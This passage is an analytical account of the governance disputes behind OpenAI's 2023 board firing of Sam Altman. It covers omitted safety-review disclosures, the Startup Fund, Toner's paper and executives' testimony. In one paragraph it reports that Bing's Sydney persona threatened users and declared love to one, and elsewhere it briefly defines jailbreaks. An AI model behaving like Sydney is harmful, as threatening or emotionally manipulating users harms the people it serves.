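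The outside directors complained, but it is unclear whether they did anything more. They could have asked for a standing rule requiring management to notify them before any public release. Such a rule would have made later omissions much easier to judge, because Altman could no longer have said that he thought a launch was too small to mention.

### Three features and one approval

At a meeting in the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had approved only one, according to TBPN Digest. The account of the meeting comes from Hagey's reporting, which the education company DeepLearning.AI summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

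McCauley supported this account under oath. When one of Musk's lawyers asked whether Altman's statement that the DSB had approved all three was among the incidents that led to his dismissal, she answered, "Yes, that was a factor."

This is more serious than the ChatGPT complaint, though far fewer people have heard of it. Altman gave his directors a specific assurance about safety review that could be checked against documents, and two thirds of it was wrong. Because he raised the subject himself, there is no need to guess what he should have thought important enough to mention.

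The documents cannot show whether Altman knew he was wrong. He could have made an honest mistake by repeating what a colleague told him or by thinking a review still under way had finished. At the trial, he answered this kind of testimony in general terms. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

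For Toner, the practical consequence was similar either way. She had caught the error only because she asked for the paperwork. Directors can do that occasionally, but a part-time board cannot check the documents behind everything its chief executive says, and having to do so would remove most of the benefit of his reporting to it.

### Microsoft's test in India

Around the same time, Microsoft began testing a version of GPT-4 in India, before the model's public release and without the DSB's approval. TBPN Digest reports that Altman and Brockman did not mention this during a six-hour board meeting. An independent director heard about it afterwards in a hallway conversation.

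McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's failure to disclose the test was another of the incidents that led to his dismissal. Toner also testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that she had learned that Microsoft had released a version without the DSB's approval.

Microsoft, not OpenAI, ran the test and bypassed a panel it had helped to create. The complaint against Altman is that he did not mention the breach at the meeting. This assumes that he knew about it by then, as Hagey's account implies. If he did, his silence is hard to explain by other priorities, since the meeting lasted six hours and the company's main partner had just ignored the main safeguard on OpenAI's most powerful model. The charitable explanation is that Altman thought the test was small and the lapse was something the two companies' staffs could sort out.

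People also disagree about how much the lapse mattered. Zvi considers it more than a trivial oversight. He identifies the system tested as Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in February 2023 for threatening users and declaring love to one of them. Writing about Sydney ended up in the text companies use to train later models, so he argues that deploying it may have permanently affected all future AI systems.

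This seems a weak criticism of the India test in particular. Most of what people wrote about Sydney came after Microsoft launched the chatbot to a much larger audience in 2023, and that would have happened even without the earlier test. A better and plausible argument is that a proper review before the test might have caught Sydney's behaviour early. But nobody has shown that the DSB would have spotted it, and no known harm came from the test.

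Within a few months, a launch had surprised the directors, Toner had found that an assurance about safety approvals was mostly wrong, and one director had heard in a corridor that a review had been skipped. The directors' reaction did not depend on whether these events had caused harm.

### Who owned the Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund was a $175 million fund that invested in young AI companies. Its name suggested that it belonged to OpenAI, and the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned it.

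The directors found out about Altman's ownership of the fund by accident in the summer of 2023. Toner testified that D'Angelo was at a dinner where founders and investors asked him how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. Afterwards he emailed the board and possibly some executives to understand the structure better, and Altman's ownership emerged in that exchange.

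The directors first worried that the arrangement was unfair to OpenAI's investors. OpenAI was contributing to the fund and giving engineering help to its portfolio companies, but OpenAI's investors might not share in the benefit. Once the directors learned that Altman owned the fund, they also worried about his position on the board. He had presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, and he had not told them about this interest.

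According to Zvi's account of Hagey's reporting, Altman answered that the arrangement was temporary and existed for tax reasons. If so, he may have owned the fund on paper without expecting to make money from it. The $175 million was the size of the fund, not the amount Altman stood to gain. Owning the fund is also different from owning shares in OpenAI. He has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in the company, though he confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run.

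Even a nominal owner of a fund has control over it, and this mattered more at OpenAI than at most companies because OpenAI limited directors' financial stakes. Those limits applied to stakes in OpenAI's own partnership, so Altman's ownership of a separate fund may not have broken them. But the other directors needed to know about his ownership before they could judge whether it affected his independence.

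In the Helion deal, by contrast, Altman did disclose his investment. He may have regarded that investment as personal and honestly thought of the fund as OpenAI's. A less generous reading is that he knew well how disclosure worked. McCauley did not list the fund among the incidents the lawyer put to her, but Toner has named it as an example of Altman withholding information. The directors who agreed that they could not trust him may not have given each incident the same weight.

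### Attempts at closer oversight

The directors requested documents, questioned the structure of the fund and worked on rules for their own conflicts of interest. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that in autumn 2023 they also asked Sutskever for screenshots, which gave them evidence that had not come through the chief executive.

The conflict rules led to an argument in April 2023. Toner testified that between the GPT-4 demonstration and that month, the board had discussed in some detail which outside ties were acceptable for a director. It decided that a director should not be closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI. Hoffman's company, Inflection, was such a competitor. OpenAI's leaders had taken his decision to found it personally, and Sutskever wrote in October 2022 that he felt "betrayed" by the decision.

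D'Angelo's company, Quora, passed the test because its Poe service gave users access to other companies' models and Quora did not train its own. Toner was therefore surprised when Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. When she objected, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

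Toner spoke to Altman by phone and urged him to talk to D'Angelo about the communication problem before trying to remove him. Altman agreed, and the matter seemed to be settled. She later heard that Altman had either never spoken to D'Angelo about it or had used the conversation only to complain that Poe offered models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director.

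She may be right about the motive, but she is inferring it. D'Angelo did have a conflict of interest, and Loeber, an outsider, thought so too. Altman and Brockman could each have had a genuine complaint. Her account also leaves unclear whether the later conversation took place. The stronger evidence for her view is that the board had just agreed on a standard, and Altman was asking it to remove a director who met it.

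The directors also sought better information by trying to add a safety expert to the board. Heath reports that they considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, all well-known AI safety researchers, as well as Ajeya Cotra. Asked under oath whether Altman was dragging his feet, Toner called that "a fair description". She said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock and had generally proposed people with more of a commercial startup background. Her account of those proposals is better evidence of what he wanted in a director than the names his camp put forward after the firing.

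Altman's suggestions included Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the dismissal. McCauley recalled that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor in the months before it, and that Taylor may have raised a concern about conflicts because he had known Altman for a very long time. She was hesitant about this recollection. It is proper for a chief executive to suggest experienced people he knows, but a board trying to become less dependent on him has reason to hesitate before appointing his friends.

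According to Toner, Altman also wanted to donate several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Will Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman that this seemed very inappropriate, and he did not make the donation. Heath places this before Hurd first became a director, but Toner's phrase "come back onto the board" fits 2023, when Hurd had left to run for president.

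Toner saw the proposal as a "sign of total disregard for the board's independence". A director who had accepted that much help from the chief executive would have found it awkward to supervise him, whatever either man intended. Still, oversight worked in this case. Altman told the directors what he was considering, and he dropped the idea when they objected.

In their testimony, McCauley and Toner treated these events as parts of one problem. McCauley named resistance to oversight as one category of the board's worries and said Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events". She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She was also increasingly unsure whether the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful control over the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid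 and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause.

By Toner's account, Altman always had an innocent explanation for each incident. He would tell the directors that it was no big deal or that they had misinterpreted it, which helps explain why they took so long to act. A pattern can be real even if each incident in it has an innocent explanation. But her account is hard to judge, because people who have stopped trusting a colleague start to see ordinary lapses as further proof, and most of what is known about Altman's explanations at the time comes from people who had stopped believing them.

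McCauley's list of incidents needs some care for the same reason. Musk's lawyer named six, and she agreed to each in turn, so the selection was partly his. Four were the ChatGPT launch, the GPT-4 approvals, the India test and the stalled search for a safety expert. The other two date from autumn 2023. One concerned what Altman had said about Toner's place on the board, and the other concerned whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed safety review.

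### The WilmerHale review and the case for Altman

The strongest support for Altman's side comes from the WilmerHale inquiry. A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board fired Altman because its relationship with him had broken down and it had lost trust in him. The firm found that the directors had not acted out of worry about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the firm, the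 board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer its concerns.

Altman had apparently answered some of the complaints one at a time, but the directors never gave him the whole list and a chance to reply. A fuller inquiry might have shown whether he knew that the DSB had not approved two of the GPT-4 features, or when he heard about the test in India.

The case for Altman is that he ran a fast-growing company with an informal culture and did not tell a part-time board about everything. ChatGPT seemed minor when it came out, Microsoft caused the lapse in India, and the Startup Fund had a tax explanation. He did bring important work to the directors, as he did with the demonstration in the summer of 2022, and no known harm followed from any of the lapses. On this view, the directors judged his character by a series of ordinary management failings.

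Some of the review's findings support the directors. WilmerHale concluded that their public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that the summary did not explain where the loss of trust came from. She also took the review to mean that the board should not have fired Altman. That goes too far, because the finding that his conduct did not require removal leaves open whether removal was a reasonable choice.

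Zilis testified that she was most concerned that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Since OpenAI released only the summary, outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale examined the GPT-4 approvals or the India test and thought them minor, or what Altman told its lawyers about them.

Toner and McCauley's complaint about the GPT-4 features was that Altman had told them something untrue about a safety review, which they could object to without believing that the features were dangerous. Their accounts are therefore more consistent with the finding on product safety than some people suggest when they read it as showing that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal. Schizer took the same position at the trial when Musk's lawyer asked him about GPT-4 Turbo. He said that, assuming Altman had released the model without review and falsely said that none was necessary, a board could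 not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

The reply is that directors should respond in proportion, and that if nothing dangerous happened and the mistakes were honest, a board can fix its reporting rules and keep its chief executive. When OpenAI published the summary, it also announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, more board committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The old board could have set up a hotline itself, which would have given staff a regular way to report something like the India test, so that directors did not have to hear about it in a hallway.

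## The dispute over Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023, Altman complained about a published policy paper that Helen Toner, one of OpenAI's directors, had co-written. The paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic. The directors, for their part, mostly complained about things Altman had failed to tell them.

Toner wrote the paper, "Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals", with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where she worked, published it. Altman then tried to remove her from OpenAI's board. The attempt hurt his standing with the other directors more than the paper hurt Toner's, because some of them came to believe he had lied to them while doing so.

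### What the paper is about

The paper examines how governments and companies can show what they intend to do with AI, and how others can tell whether to believe them. According to CSET's executive summary, countries and companies are competing to deploy more capable systems, and if they misread each other's intentions, they could stumble into a conflict neither side wanted.

Ordinary statements don't help much, because any company can say that it takes safety seriously, and a careless company has as much reason to say so as a careful one. *Decoding Intentions* therefore looks at costly signals, which are statements or actions that carry a political, reputational or financial cost for the sender if it backs down or breaks its word. The paper describes four kinds, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes the amount.

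| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Tools that keep account of how data centres use AI chips |
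| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can offset them over time | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

A company that plans to skip its safety tests has a reason not to promise them in public, because it would look bad when people found out. So outsiders can learn something from such a promise, but only if they can find out whether the company kept it.

*Decoding Intentions* applies these ideas in three case studies. They cover military AI, governments that promote "democratic AI" (AI designed to respect things like human rights and privacy), and companies that develop and release large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

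OpenAI and Anthropic appear only as examples in the case study on companies, and the executive summary names no AI company. The one-page version, CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, ends by advising policymakers to use costly signals in scenario planning and in practice exercises with allies and competitor nations. Most of the paper is plainly meant for people who work on foreign policy and defence.

### What it says about OpenAI and Anthropic

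The paper cites both companies as examples of AI developers that went beyond public statements to show they were serious about safety. OpenAI's example is the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's risks that the company published at the model's launch in March 2023. According to the paper, researchers who wanted to understand those risks received the card well.

"Decoding Intentions" also says the GPT-4 system card was less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company's other actions overshadowed it, mainly the release of ChatGPT four months earlier.

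The paper's account of that release is fairly generous. It says that OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a "relatively inconspicuous" research preview, and that the company "presumably" did not feel the need for such detailed safety testing because its customers were already widely using the underlying model, GPT-3.5. The defence of Altman over the launch is much the same. Toner was a sitting director and could have asked about the company's reasons, so the word "presumably" suggests that she and her co-authors kept to public information and left out whatever she had learned on the board.

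*Decoding Intentions* criticizes the effects of ChatGPT's release, which created a sense of urgency at the big technology companies. Competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google set up a "green lane" to release products faster. The paper says this "seems strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI and others had said they wanted to avoid. It also mentions criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of people who label data, and "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

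*Decoding Intentions* gives the example of Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. The paper says this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". It classes the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue it could have earned. It says Anthropic's motive was to encourage better norms in the industry, not to win a bigger share of the market later.

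In the paper, "frantic corner-cutting" refers to the companies that were rushing to catch up, though a quick reader could easily take it as an accusation against OpenAI. The rest of the paper is also cautiously worded, and the criticisms of OpenAI that it lists were already public.

The comparison favours Anthropic, and someone at OpenAI could reasonably have found it unfair. The authors explain why OpenAI's signal did not work very well, but they take Anthropic's good motives largely on trust. Outsiders can see that a company has delayed a product, but they can't easily see how much money it gave up or whether the product was ready. The authors should have been more sceptical of this example, since their paper is about how to tell whether organisations mean what they say.

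Some press summaries made the paper sound harsher than it is. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes it as criticising the hype that ChatGPT generated and the race to the bottom it may have started. The New Yorker wrote that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI for "stoking the flames of AI hype". Both summaries have some basis, but neither conveys that the paper also used OpenAI as an example of good practice.

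### Altman's complaint and Toner's defence

Altman raised the paper with Toner a few weeks before his dismissal. The New York Times first reported that the two had met to discuss it. In a longer December article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted, the Times reported that he called her and told her the paper "could cause problems". There may have been both a call and a meeting.

Altman later explained his objection in an email to colleagues, which The New York Times saw. He complained that Toner's paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's efforts to keep its technology safe while praising Anthropic's approach. He said he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

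Altman had a point, and Toner's own theory helps explain why. Directors have good reasons not to criticise their own organisation, so people tend to believe them when they do. A regulator or journalist might pay much more attention to mild criticism from an OpenAI director than to the same criticism from an unconnected academic.

The FTC part of the complaint is harder to judge. The New York Times says the investigation was about the data OpenAI used to build its technology, while Futurism says it was about a data breach that exposed users' personal information. Both could be true. In either case, the investigation had little to do with the paper's main criticism, that ChatGPT had made other companies hurry. The paper's brief mention of copyright is the closest it comes to the subject of the investigation.

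Still, a company under investigation usually wants its directors to be careful about what they publish, even on related subjects. Altman could reasonably worry that the FTC might use the paper, even if he couldn't show that it would. But Toner and her co-authors repeated criticisms that the FTC could already have read elsewhere.

"Reprimanded" was a strange word for Altman to use, because he answered to the board and Toner was one of its members. He could tell her, as a fellow director, that she had made a mistake, but he had no authority to discipline her. Perhaps he was writing loosely to colleagues who were angry about the paper, or he may have thought of the outside directors as people who worked for him.

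Toner defended the paper as academic work about how hard it is for the public to understand what countries and companies intend to do with AI. She offered to write an apology to the board, and Altman accepted. According to The Wall Street Journal, she told the other directors that she wished she had phrased some things better. She had been writing for academics and had not expected a wider audience. Some OpenAI executives answered that everything connected with the company ended up in the press.

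That was a sensible warning, but the paper seems to have caused no public controversy before the firing. It became famous because reporters were trying to find out why the board had dismissed Altman.

Toner's apology did not settle the matter. In the email he sent afterwards, Altman wrote that he and Toner did not seem to agree about how much damage the paper had done. He evidently thought, probably correctly, that Toner was sorry about the wording but did not accept that the paper had been a serious mistake.

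### The executives' messages about effective altruism

Senior people at OpenAI later discussed whether Toner should leave the board, according to a person whom The New York Times describes as involved in the conversations. Sutskever, the chief scientist, took part. Only directors could remove a director, so most executives had no formal say, yet they were discussing the removal of someone who was supposed to supervise them.

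Some of them also worried about Toner's link to effective altruism through her old job at Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the best-known effective altruist, had just been convicted of fraud. The Wall Street Journal reported that leaders and employees at OpenAI increasingly feared that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists".

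On 15 November, two days before the board announced Altman's dismissal, executives discussed this in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. One senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the Journal took to mean that the company should distance itself further from the movement.

Some commentators saw the messages as proof that Altman had used the paper as a pretext and really wanted Toner out because of her link to effective altruism. If so, he had given the other directors a false reason for removing her.

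The messages are not enough evidence to support this. The published fragments are a few words long and come from an unnamed executive who may not have been speaking for Altman. They were also written some weeks after Altman first complained about the paper. Altman could easily have been angry about the paper and also have thought that OpenAI would be better off with fewer directors from one small movement.

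There was a reasonable case for that second view, and Altman could have put it to the whole board. But the directors would then have asked who would replace Toner, and they had been unable to agree on new members for months. A complaint about one paper was easier to act on because it did not require deciding what kind of board OpenAI should have.

Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. This makes another early theory, that the Slack messages turned him against Altman, very unlikely.

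### What Altman told the other directors

Nobody seriously disputes that Altman tried to remove Toner from the board. A person familiar with his point of view told The New Yorker that he admitted being "ham-fisted" about it. The disagreement is about what he said to the other directors, whom he approached one at a time.

Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point". Even with Sutskever and Brockman, Altman was one vote short of removing her, so it would have helped him a great deal if people thought McCauley already agreed.

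According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Altman called other directors and said that McCauley wanted Toner removed. When directors later asked McCauley about this, she said it was "absolutely false". Time magazine, without naming McCauley, similarly reported that Altman told one director that another believed Toner should go immediately. With Toner and McCauley excluded, the only directors he could have told were Brockman, D'Angelo and Sutskever.

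According to The New Yorker, directors compared notes, and some felt Altman had misrepresented them as supporting Toner's removal. One of the magazine's sources said that Altman would "play them off against each other by lying about what other people thought", and that he had done so for years.

Three publications told the same story, but they may not confirm one another, because the same one or two people may have spoken to all three. They all relied on anonymous people who knew the board's side, and on a board of six there can't have been many of those.

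McCauley has since supported the story under oath. In deposition extracts that Heath published, Musk's lawyer asks her whether the incidents that led the board to fire Altman included his "misrepresentation about you allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board", and she answers yes.

McCauley's sworn answer was a single word in response to a leading question, and it doesn't establish what she and Altman said to each other. But she is the best witness to her own opinion, and her answer matches what she had reportedly told her colleagues in 2023, before any lawsuit.

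Altman's side has never publicly given a detailed account of the calls. In December 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson said McCauley's version "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations", and that the company looked forward to an independent review. A source on Altman's side told The New Yorker that Altman had not tried to manipulate the board.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Altman about his honesty in general. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Altman denied telling lies to advance his business interests. Asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he said, "I do not think so." He also accepted that he must have been untruthful at some time in his life. He did not address what he said about McCauley in any of these answers.

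Altman badly wanted support and may have honestly misread McCauley's view. People often say sympathetic things to an angry colleague, and McCauley could have agreed that the paper was unwise without wanting Toner to leave. Even Toner regretted some of its wording.

That explanation is harder to believe if he really said "obviously" or "immediately", since both words suggest there was little doubt about what McCauley thought. He could easily have avoided the problem by letting McCauley speak for herself. It seems very likely that he gave at least one director a wrong account of her position, but it is much less clear whether he knew it was wrong.

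When Altman tried to remove D'Angelo from the board that April, he emailed the directors, so Toner could see his reason and object to it. This time he spoke to people separately, so nobody could check what he was saying until the directors talked to each other without him. Even if he had good reasons both times, he had now tried to remove two of the three independent directors in about seven months.

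### Whether a director should have published it

Sutskever also disliked the paper, though he soon afterwards voted with Toner to dismiss Altman. In his 2025 deposition, he called it "a strange thing for her to do". Asked whether it was appropriate for a member of OpenAI's board, he said, "I thought it was not far from obviously inappropriate."

This is more persuasive coming from Sutskever than it would be from one of Altman's allies. But his memory was vague, and he could recall only that the paper had praised Anthropic, not what it had criticised. He also still had a large financial interest in OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyer was questioning him.

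There is a good case that Toner was wrong to publish. Directors are expected to be loyal to their organisation and normally raise criticisms in the boardroom. Unlike an ordinary researcher, Toner could question Altman directly and ask for documents. By praising Anthropic in public, she may also have helped a company that was competing with OpenAI for staff and customers.

Toner also seems to have given Altman no warning about the paper, judging by her apology for not foreseeing how people would read it. This is awkward for her, because one of her own complaints was that he had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release. The two events were not equally important, but in both cases someone thought the matter too minor to mention and colleagues later disagreed.

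The main argument on Toner's side is that studying this subject was her job. OpenAI did not pay its outside directors, and it had appointed her knowing that she worked on AI policy at a research centre. A paper about how companies release language models could hardly leave out the company that had released ChatGPT. If the paper had only praised OpenAI, it would have been worthless as research, and readers would have had good reason to suspect a conflict of interest.

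Toner might have been wise to ask her co-authors to write the pages on OpenAI without her, or to take her name off the paper. But if OpenAI wanted directors who knew a lot about AI policy, it had to expect some of them to publish work about AI companies.

OpenAI's charitable status also partly supports Toner's position. A director with a duty to shareholders would find it hard to justify praising a competitor, but Toner's duty was to OpenAI's mission. OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom on safety, so pointing out in a paper that ChatGPT may have helped start one was arguably within the spirit of her role.

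The mission can't justify everything a director might publish, though. Altman could reply that a paper that hurt OpenAI also hurt the mission. Toner also had to consider whether publishing a few critical paragraphs would do more good than raising the same points privately with the board, where she had a vote.

On balance, Toner was reasonable to publish the paper but careless not to mention it to the board first. No one has pointed to a rule she broke, and the conflict-of-interest standard the directors had agreed on by April concerned ties to competing companies. If the board was unhappy, it could have asked directors to share drafts of any future writing about OpenAI or its competitors.

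Altman was also entitled to think that this was not enough. There is nothing wrong with a director proposing that another should leave after losing confidence in them. He could have made the proposal at a board meeting with Toner present, where she could have answered him and everybody would have known what McCauley thought.

### How much the paper had to do with the firing

In the first days after the dismissal, the paper looked like the obvious explanation. Futurism said the conflict between Altman and Toner seemed to have been the "main catalyst". The Daily Beast labelled its article *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* "Tables turned", which suggests that Toner was retaliating.

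It is fair to be suspicious of Toner's motives, since Altman had been trying to remove her from the board a few weeks before she voted to fire him. But three other directors also voted to fire him, and he had not been trying to remove any of them that autumn. If Toner wanted revenge, she still had to persuade Sutskever, who had recently supported her removal.

The dates also count against the paper being the main cause. By the time it came out, the directors already knew about the mistaken GPT-4 approvals, the test in India and the Startup Fund, and Altman had tried to push out D'Angelo. In September he met investors in the Middle East to discuss a project to make AI chips, and the board was concerned that he was not sharing all his plans, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Fortune (2023), summarising a Wall Street Journal interview with Toner, reports that she and Altman had often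 clashed since she joined the board in 2021.

The paper appeared in late October, about three weeks before the directors voted. The Star-Advertiser, citing unnamed sources, reports that Sutskever and the independent directors had been talking behind Altman's back "for months". That phrase may be loose, but if it is even roughly right, the conversations began before the dispute over the paper.

The directors' testimony supports this. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, report that Toner named Sutskever as the starting point, because he had contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", which Piedmont Exedra lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders at OpenAI had raised. What Altman said about McCauley and Toner would have come under lies, along with other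 statements.

These witnesses had a reason to play down the paper, since it would be embarrassing to admit to firing a famous chief executive over a dispute about a think-tank report. Time's sources, who were familiar with the board's discussions, also said the episode did not prompt the decision. They called it one of several incidents that convinced the four directors they could not trust Altman.

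Toner made the dispute sound more important in her 2024 podcast interview. Fortune (2024) reports her as saying that tensions reached a crisis point after the paper. This doesn't really contradict her testimony that there was no single cause. The directors could have had many reasons to dismiss Altman, and the events of October could explain why they acted when they did.

Sutskever's vote is the best evidence that the paper itself did not decide Altman's removal. He thought the paper was close to obviously inappropriate, largely agreeing with Altman, and had at one point wanted Toner to leave the board. He still cast one of the four votes to fire Altman.

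Unlike the earlier incidents, the attempt to remove Toner gave the directors a statement they could check themselves. Toner had needed paperwork to find out about the GPT-4 approvals, and the directors had learned by chance who owned the Startup Fund. But when Altman told people what McCauley thought, the directors could ask her. Her answer was hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding of how a technology company works, because it concerned her own views.

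Altman's effort to replace Toner also gave the directors considering his removal a reason to hurry. If he had replaced her with an ally, there would no longer have been a majority for removing him. The directors may have noticed this before they heard about his calls, but the calls made it a practical problem.

If Altman had accepted Toner's apology and dropped the matter, the directors would still have had their older complaints, and Sutskever would still have wanted a new chief executive. The board might well have dismissed Altman anyway, though perhaps not in November. The directors would have had more time to question him and check what others had told them, and Toner's paper on costly signals would probably have stayed obscure.

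## What senior executives told directors about Altman

In the autumn of 2023, at least two of Altman's senior executives privately told the independent directors that he said different things to different people, which the directors also thought. These executives included Sutskever, who had grievances of his own, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

Murati worked with Altman every day, while the outside directors saw him mostly at meetings, so she could tell them things they could not otherwise learn. But her position is unclear. She criticised Altman in writing more than a year before his dismissal and later gave directors evidence against him. She then campaigned for his return, but stood by her criticisms in sworn testimony played at the 2026 trial. She left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

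### What Murati wrote in 2022

Murati set out her complaints about Altman's management in a document dated 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she apparently gave it to Altman himself.

She wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was producing "chaos and churn". OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything at once, because the pressure to change priorities and move people around never stopped. She also disliked how the company set its goals. The main one was $100 million in revenue, and as she understood Altman's position, it did not matter how OpenAI reached it.

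She also complained about how Altman dealt with her. He would tell her that some team or person was failing, but also that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to bring such worries to her directly. "I don't want to find out from others," she wrote. When he was unsure about something, she wanted him to come to her and set up detailed reviews until he understood it. She also asked him to propose changes through official channels.

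Hardly any of this accuses Altman of lying. It reads like a senior manager's complaint about a meddling founder, and people at many fast-growing startups could have written something similar. But the document is useful because of its early date. In September 2022 the board still had nine members and was in no position to remove Altman, so Murati can hardly have been building a case for his dismissal. She had also taken her criticism to him first.

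### Telling people opposite things

Murati's later criticism was more serious. When a lawyer asked in her deposition whether she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest by the autumn of 2023, she answered, "Not always," according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). She also agreed that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and set other executives against one another.

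The jury saw the recording on 6 May 2026. Bensinger and Babu (2026) quote her main concern as Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was "creating chaos". (Bloomberg has her saying this about Musk, which is probably a slip, since Musk had left the board in 2018 and she had used the same word in her 2022 complaints to Altman.)

This habit could damage a company. Suppose two executives disagree about a project and Altman tells each of them that he agrees. Both return to their teams believing they have his support. When their plans conflict, each has reason to think the other is defying Altman. He has avoided an awkward conversation but left the executives with a dispute that only he can settle.

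Murati said that Altman was sometimes deceptive. She also testified that he told people what they wanted to hear, and that he put off controversial decisions or never made them, as Robertson and colleagues report. This second description sounds like someone who hates to disappoint people, and a chief executive could behave that way without meaning to deceive anyone. But since Murati also called him deceptive, she evidently didn't attribute everything to a dislike of conflict.

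By her account, the problems continued after Altman came back. This makes it less likely that she had exaggerated them in 2023 to help the directors. She stayed for roughly another ten months, which also suggests that she could tolerate them.

Murati's description would have sounded familiar to the directors. Some of them believed Altman had misreported McCauley's views while trying to remove Toner, and Murati was describing the same habit in his dealings with staff.

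### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety review

The best-documented example concerns whether the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) needed to review GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023.

According to Murati, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided that it did not. She then checked with Jason Kwon, the senior legal executive, whose answer did not match what Altman had told her. When a lawyer asked her in the deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

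This is better evidence than most of what the directors had. Murati heard the statement herself, it concerned a fact she could check, and she asked the person most likely to know. Sutskever also included screenshots of some of the messages in his memo to the independent directors, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

The evidence that Altman knew he was wrong is weaker. GPT-4 had already been tested for a long time, and someone could honestly think that a cheaper version did not need a second review. Kwon might have said something tentative that Altman took as a yes. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Kwon had really been disturbed by his discussions with Altman on the subject, which suggests that the two men had at least talked about it. Sutskever could not say, because he had heard the story from Murati and had never asked Kwon.

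But Altman had already given the directors a wrong assurance about the DSB, concerning the three GPT-4 features. Both errors understated how much review was needed, and honest mistakes should sometimes overstate it too. Two cases are too few to prove much, though, and overstatements are less likely to come to light, because nobody would have complained if Altman had wrongly said that a model needed a review.

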